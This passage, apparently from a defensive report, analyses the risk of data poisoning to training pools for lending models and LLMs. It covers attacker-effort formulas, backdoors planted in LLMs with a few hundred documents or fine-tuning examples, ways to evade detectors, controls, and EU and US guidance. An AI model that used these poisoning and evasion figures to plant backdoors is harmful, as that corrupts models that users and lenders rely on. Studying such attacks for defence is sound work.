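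As of December 2026, no developer of a large language model seems to have publicly confirmed that data poisoned by outsiders had affected a model it released. This lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety from hidden attacks, because the attacker wants to stay unnoticed, the victim may never find the trigger, and a company that does find it has reasons to keep quiet. If each of 50 successful attacks had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of them did.

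Open campaigns differ from quiet attacks because their members want attention. If Poison Fountain's supporters could point to a model that reliably writes worse code because of their work, they would have good reason to publish the prompts, and others could check them. They may also claim successes that aren't theirs, such as when a search summary repeats a recent Reddit post. The lack of a repeatable example from a model with search turned off is therefore some evidence against the campaigners' claims, but it doesn't help estimate how many quiet attacks have worked.

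## How an operator can assess the risk to a given pool

A data operator can assess the risk to its pool by estimating how hard an attack would be, since nobody knows how often attackers poison training pools and the risk can't be estimated from past cases. The difficulty depends on how much access an attacker has and how likely someone is to find the poison. Both differ from source to source, so an average for the whole pool would hide the weakest source.

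### Five questions about each source

For every source in the pool, the operator can ask:

- Who can write to it? The answer includes everyone who can add or change a record before training, such as a contributor's staff, annotators, administrators of the storage system and, for crawled pages, the public.
- What share of training does it receive? A high blending weight gives each poisoned record more exposure.
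- How likely is the operator to find a bad record before training? This depends on the detector, but also on whether there is anything to compare the record with, such as an earlier release or the original loan file.
- What will people use the model for? A false link does most harm in a model that makes decisions about people, and a hidden command does most harm in an agent that can run it.
- Can the operator undo the damage? Retraining a small model may take minutes, while retraining a large language model can cost as much as the original run.

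The number of attempts an attack takes depends on how easily the attacker can add data to the pool and how likely the operator is to detect it. The model's intended use determines which attacks are worth including in the calculation. A source needs a wider safety margin if the damage it could cause is hard to undo.

### Counting an attacker's attempts

Suppose an attacker makes N attempts to place a poisoned record. A fraction q of them enter the pool, and a detector with recall r then removes a fraction r of those. On average, N·q·(1 − r) poisoned records remain. An attacker who needs a poison count of K therefore has to make

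N = K / (q(1 − r))

attempts. The table uses K = 250, the number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, and takes the first two values of q from the measurements of web comments and Wikipedia edits.

| Attacker | q | Attempts if r = 0.9 | Attempts if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on randomly chosen web pages | 0.0013 | 1.9 million | 190,000 |
| Editor who times changes to Wikipedia's snapshots | 0.065 | 38,500 | 3,850 |
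| Insider with write access | 1 | 2,500 | 250 |

The work per attempt differs between rows. Most pages have no comment section, so the commenter would post only about 63,000 comments in 1.9 million attempts. The Wikipedia figure assumes that moderators don't ban the editor's accounts first. An insider can alter 2,500 records with a short script.

The commenter's q already includes the quality filters of one public corpus, so r has to describe a further detector, or the operator will count the same filters twice. N attempts produce 250 successes only on average, so an attacker who makes exactly N has roughly an even chance of falling short. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, making about 11% more of them raises the chance of reaching 250 to around 95%. The attempts often aren't independent, because a single rule can remove every copy of a text or every page of a site.

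Detection can expose the attacker as well as remove poisoned records, but the formula accounts only for the removal. If an insider alters 2,500 records and the detector has 90% recall, it will flag about 2,250 of them, and the access logs may link them all to one account. If staff examined every flag and always recognised poison, even 1% recall would probably uncover an attack that used 250 records. The chance of the detector missing all 250 is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, provided it misses them independently. In a large web crawl, nobody has time to read every flag, so detection usually only removes documents.

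### How far to trust K and r

K is the least certain number in the formula. A K of 250 holds for the gibberish backdoor. The agent backdoor gave erratic results even with 50,000 documents, while a single copied row was often enough to reverse one chosen prediction in a small table. With r = 0.9, an insider needs 10 attempts if K is 1 and 500,000 if K is 50,000. The web commenter would have to try 385 million pages to reach a K of 50,000.

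A false link has no fixed K, because clean records about the same attribute dilute it. An operator can therefore list the outcomes that would do serious harm in the model's intended use and take the smallest K that experiments support for any of them. If training repeats a source ten times, a cautious operator might also divide K by ten for that source, since nobody has established how well repeated documents can replace different ones.

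The value of r depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the detector can score drafts in private and submit only those that pass. Every submitted record then gets past the detector, so r is zero for this attacker even if it is 0.9 in the operator's own tests. If only one draft in ten passes, the attacker has to write ten times as many, which takes little effort when a language model writes them. Operators of web pools can't assume that attackers lack a copy, because many filtering pipelines are public.

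Even partial knowledge can be enough to evade a detector. For example, a simple change in the length of the poisoned passages cut one detector's recall from 100% to 1.4%. At that recall, the web commenter would need about 195,000 attempts instead of 1.9 million. The last column of the table is therefore safer to plan from, and the difference between the two columns shows how much the operator relies on the detector.

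### A lending pool and a web blend

The same questions lead to different concerns in a closed group of ten banks and in a blend built mostly from crawled pages.

| Question | Ten-member lending pool | Open web blend |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Staff at ten banks and whoever runs the server | Anyone who can publish a page or comment, as well as vendors, annotators and the operator's staff |
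| What share of training? | 10% for each bank | Very little for most sites, much more for a few curated sources |
| Will anyone find a bad record? | Probably, if an auditor can compare it with independent evidence | Rarely, since most pages have no trusted original |
| What is the model for? | Decisions on loans | Many tasks, including some that the operator can't foresee |
| Can the operator undo the damage? | Retraining is cheap, but refused applicants may have gone elsewhere | Retraining is expensive, and people may keep using copies they have downloaded |

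In the ten-party experiments, the false links required 1,000 poisoned records in a pool of 20,000, or half of one member's records. A member controls its own data, so q is 1, and without a detector it needs exactly 1,000 attempts. If the operator removed half of the poisoned records before training, the member would have to falsify all 2,000 of its records to leave 1,000 in the pool. A detector with recall above 50% would therefore stop a single member from carrying out this attack, though a weaker version might still do some harm. The simple checks in those experiments didn't reliably reach that recall.

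Every member of the lending pool can thus carry out the attack, and the risk depends mainly on whether any of them wants to. If each bank independently has a 2% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 18%. The operator can lower it by making the attack a bad bargain. Let G be the profit from a successful attack, L the loss if the others catch the bank, and d the chance that they do. The attack pays only if

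(1 − d)G > dL, or d < G/(G + L)

Suppose the bank could gain €1 million by picking up wrongly rejected customers, and would lose €9 million in damages and lost business if caught. A 10% chance of detection is then enough to remove the expected profit.

A small random audit can catch widespread falsification, but a larger one is needed to reliably catch a few false records. If a bank has falsified half of its records and an auditor checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are genuine is about one in a thousand. If it has falsified only 50 of 2,000, an audit of ten misses the fraud 78% of the time, and an audit of 100 misses it about 8% of the time. The auditor needs evidence that the bank can't rewrite, for example from the applicants or a credit bureau. Calculating the bank's profit and loss is also of little use for assessing the risk from an employee with a grudge or an intruder with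 a stolen password, who wouldn't bear the bank's losses.

Motives are much less useful for assessing the open web blend. So many people can publish web pages that the operator should assume somebody wants to poison the model, as the organisers of Poison Fountain openly do. The risk then depends on whether an attacker can get enough documents into the corpus. At the archiving and filtering rates measured for the tarpit, one such site would get about 15 documents in over six months. An attacker would need 17 such sites to reach 250 documents, or about 170 sites if a further detector caught 90% of the documents. The Pravda network already has about 150 sites, so a well-funded group could run about that many, though Pravda's sites may not be archived or filtered at the same rates.

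The most exposed source in a web blend may be one of the smallest. Between 50 and 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5. If nobody checks the work, a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples has a q close to 1 and needs fewer than 100 attempts. An operator that spent its whole budget on filtering the crawl would still be exposed to this easier attack.

### What each control changes

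| Control | What it changes | Where it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels that survive merging | Raise r by letting the operator compare sources | Poison spread thinly over many sources |
| A cap on each source's weight | Reduces the training that surviving poison receives | Attacks that need very few records |
| Hashes and signed records | Bring q close to zero for changes made after signing | False records from the signer |
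| Delayed intake | Lowers q where moderators correct bad edits | Sites that nobody moderates |
| Restricted write access | Reduces the number of people whose q is 1 | People who keep their access |
| Holdout tests by source | Raise r for poison that harms measured performance | Backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Removing a source and retraining | Shortens the time the poison can do harm | Harm done before anyone notices |

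A 100-byte source label on each of 100 million documents takes up 10 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the text itself. Labels let an operator identify a source's records, which it must do to cap, test or remove that source. The main difficulty is keeping the labels when software merges near-duplicates or a language model rewrites a page. A merged record may need several labels.

Hashes and signatures protect records after they leave their source. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system in which a dataset's creator computes hashes of the data and labels, lists them in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. Whoever trains the model checks the signature and hashes first. Large files can have a separate hash for each chunk, which helps locate a change. The system also covers training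 software, so it could reveal an unauthorised change to the code that draws random numbers, where the undetectable backdoors described earlier originate.

Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers and signing keys are secure. Their system can't detect that a bank falsified its loan records before signing them, but the signature makes it hard for the bank to blame somebody else. Computing hashes takes little computation, but on web datasets a strict hash check also discards many images with harmless changes.

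*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that everyone who revises a dataset sign the revision and that an append-only log preserve the earlier versions. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the operator should stop the run and audit the database. These measures make it much harder for an insider to change the data secretly, unless the insider also controls the log and the keys.

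Restricting write access lowers the risk before any of these checks begin. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of misusing it or losing a password to an attacker. With 200 people, the chance of at least one incident is 18%, and with 20 it is 2%. Requiring a second person to approve bulk changes reduces the risk further, but it also slows corrections when a hospital or bank finds an honest mistake.

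Delaying the use of new contributions helps only if somebody checks them in the meantime. On Wikipedia, a day's review would cut the share of vandalism that survives from a half to a tenth, so an attacker would need five times as many edits to get the same amount through. The delay also makes the data older, which matters more for news than for an encyclopaedia.

Capping a source's weight reduces the model's exposure to poison even if the operator can't find it. In the earlier example of a trillion-token run, cutting the curated source's weight from 10% to 2% would reduce the poisoned tokens from 100 million to 20 million, but the model would also learn less from some of the operator's best data. Caps on the number of pages from each domain are easier to evade. An attacker who needs 250 pages to remain in the dataset under a cap of ten per domain needs 25 domains, which cost only $250 a year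 at $10 each.

For crawled data, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest trusting an item only if many websites carry it. A lone attacker would then have to plant the item on many sites, but a network like Pravda already publishes the same article on many sites, so counting domains would make one publisher look like a consensus. The rule would also discard most original writing, especially in languages with few websites, unless the operator applied it only to factual claims or image captions.

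Holdout tests, which leave out one source at a time, are affordable for a small model with ten contributors. The developer of a large language model would have to use smaller trial models, and testing 20 sources would still add 20% to the bill if each trial cost 1% of the main run. A small trial may also miss effects that appear only when sources combine. For a lending model, the operator could make the test more sensitive by changing one attribute at a time on the same applications. If approvals for women drop only when one bank's records are in the pool, those records warrant an audit, even if overall accuracy is unchanged.

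Removing a source is the last resort, and the operator has to prepare for it before training. The operator will need source labels, a preserved copy of the data and training code, and money for another run. Hershkovitz considers methods for removing poison from a finished model immature and costly, so retraining is the more dependable remedy. How much retraining is needed depends on when the source was used. If a suspect source appeared only in the last tenth of a run, the developer can restart from a copy of the model saved before that point. A group that trains one model per bank and combines their outputs by voting can remove a bank by dropping its model, without retraining the others.

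Retraining a poisoned model doesn't fix other models that learned from its output, and it doesn't reverse loan decisions the model has already made. A lender that recorded which model version handled each application can reconsider the people the poisoned version rejected.

### Checking records without exposing them

Members of a closed group often pool their data on the condition that nobody else can read it, but the audits described above require somebody to read some of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend using anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before training. They also recommend federated training or secure multi-party computation, in which the operator doesn't see the records, but they don't explain how to combine these methods with anomaly detection.

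The members can agree on the checks in advance and run them inside the protected hardware, which reports only the number of flags for each member. Even that number can reveal, for instance, that a bank has unusually many customers in financial trouble. Alternatively, an independent auditor can visit each bank and inspect a small random sample. With ten files from each of ten banks, the auditor sees 100 customers' records out of 20,000.

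Masking, which replaces personal details with realistic substitutes, protects customers but prevents an auditor from comparing a record with the real applicant. The bank could give each masked record a number that only the bank and the auditor can trace to the applicant. An append-only log also makes it hard to honor a customer's request for deletion, because entries can't be removed. Deletion is easier if the bank keeps the records outside the log and stores only their hashes in it, although someone may still be able to guess a short or predictable record from its hash.

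Testing for a false link with ethnicity or health also requires data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets more organisations process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An operator could presumably rely on this to look for discrimination caused by poisoning. The permission less clearly covers a general search for poison, such as one for backdoors unrelated to bias.

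### Official guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, provides a common vocabulary and a classification of attacks and countermeasures. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, meant as a basis for later standards and practice guides. It can help an operator describe who might attack and what they could control, but an operator can't use it to determine how much poison a particular pool can tolerate.

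The joint guidance of May 2025 is more practical but also isn't binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The guidance's firmest advice is that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data. Such a certificate gives the buyer somebody to hold responsible, but a supplier can truthfully sign it without having checked for poisoned data.

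The agencies write that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, but that figure is the chance of success per edit. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poison. This can help against general degradation, but the results on near-constant poison counts, published five months later, show that it gives little protection against some backdoors. One method they suggest is to create slightly altered copies of existing records, but copying the whole pool this way also copies the poisoned records, so the poison rate stays the same.

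Monitoring a model's performance can fail to reveal poisoning. The agencies suggest that a sudden change in performance points to an attack and a gradual one to ordinary drift in the data, but an attacker can add poison slowly, and a successful backdoor may not change measured performance at all. The agencies call the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort" activity and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. They set no minimum recall or maximum poison rate.

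### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act will be binding only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The article doesn't specify which measures are appropriate for which pool, or how well they must work.

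The article also doesn't make clear whether it covers a dishonest bank in a lending pool, since the bank has permission to contribute. A narrow reading of "unauthorised" would exclude the bank. A broader reading would include it, because the bank has no permission to falsify records and the sentence on attacks against training data doesn't limit who the attacker may be. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for companies. These cover internal as well as external attackers, and whether a company monitors incoming data for anomalies, reassesses the risks after retraining, and keeps logs that allow an investigation.

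The operator may have duties even if Article 15 doesn't cover the dishonest bank. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) traces data poisoning to Article 15 but erroneous data to Article 10, which deals with data quality. An operator often can't tell whether a false record is a mistake or an attack, so it makes sense to design one set of checks for both.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lending model released in November 2027 could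 therefore be exempt from Article 15 for years. The amendment leaves open whether retraining on a new pool counts as a significant design change.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A system that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management had appeared by then.

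The relevant standard for poisoning is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the two main European standards bodies, has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning, and on testing a system's resistance to it. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate the risk, and a provider may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. An estimate of K, q and r for each source could support that justification, as long as the provider also reports how uncertain the numbers are. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation, so the final requirements may differ.

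Developers who train general-purpose models on open web blends come under a separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Article 15 becomes relevant when somebody builds such a model into a high-risk system. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. A bank that uses such a model in its lending system will therefore have to get assurances about the training data through its contract with the developer.
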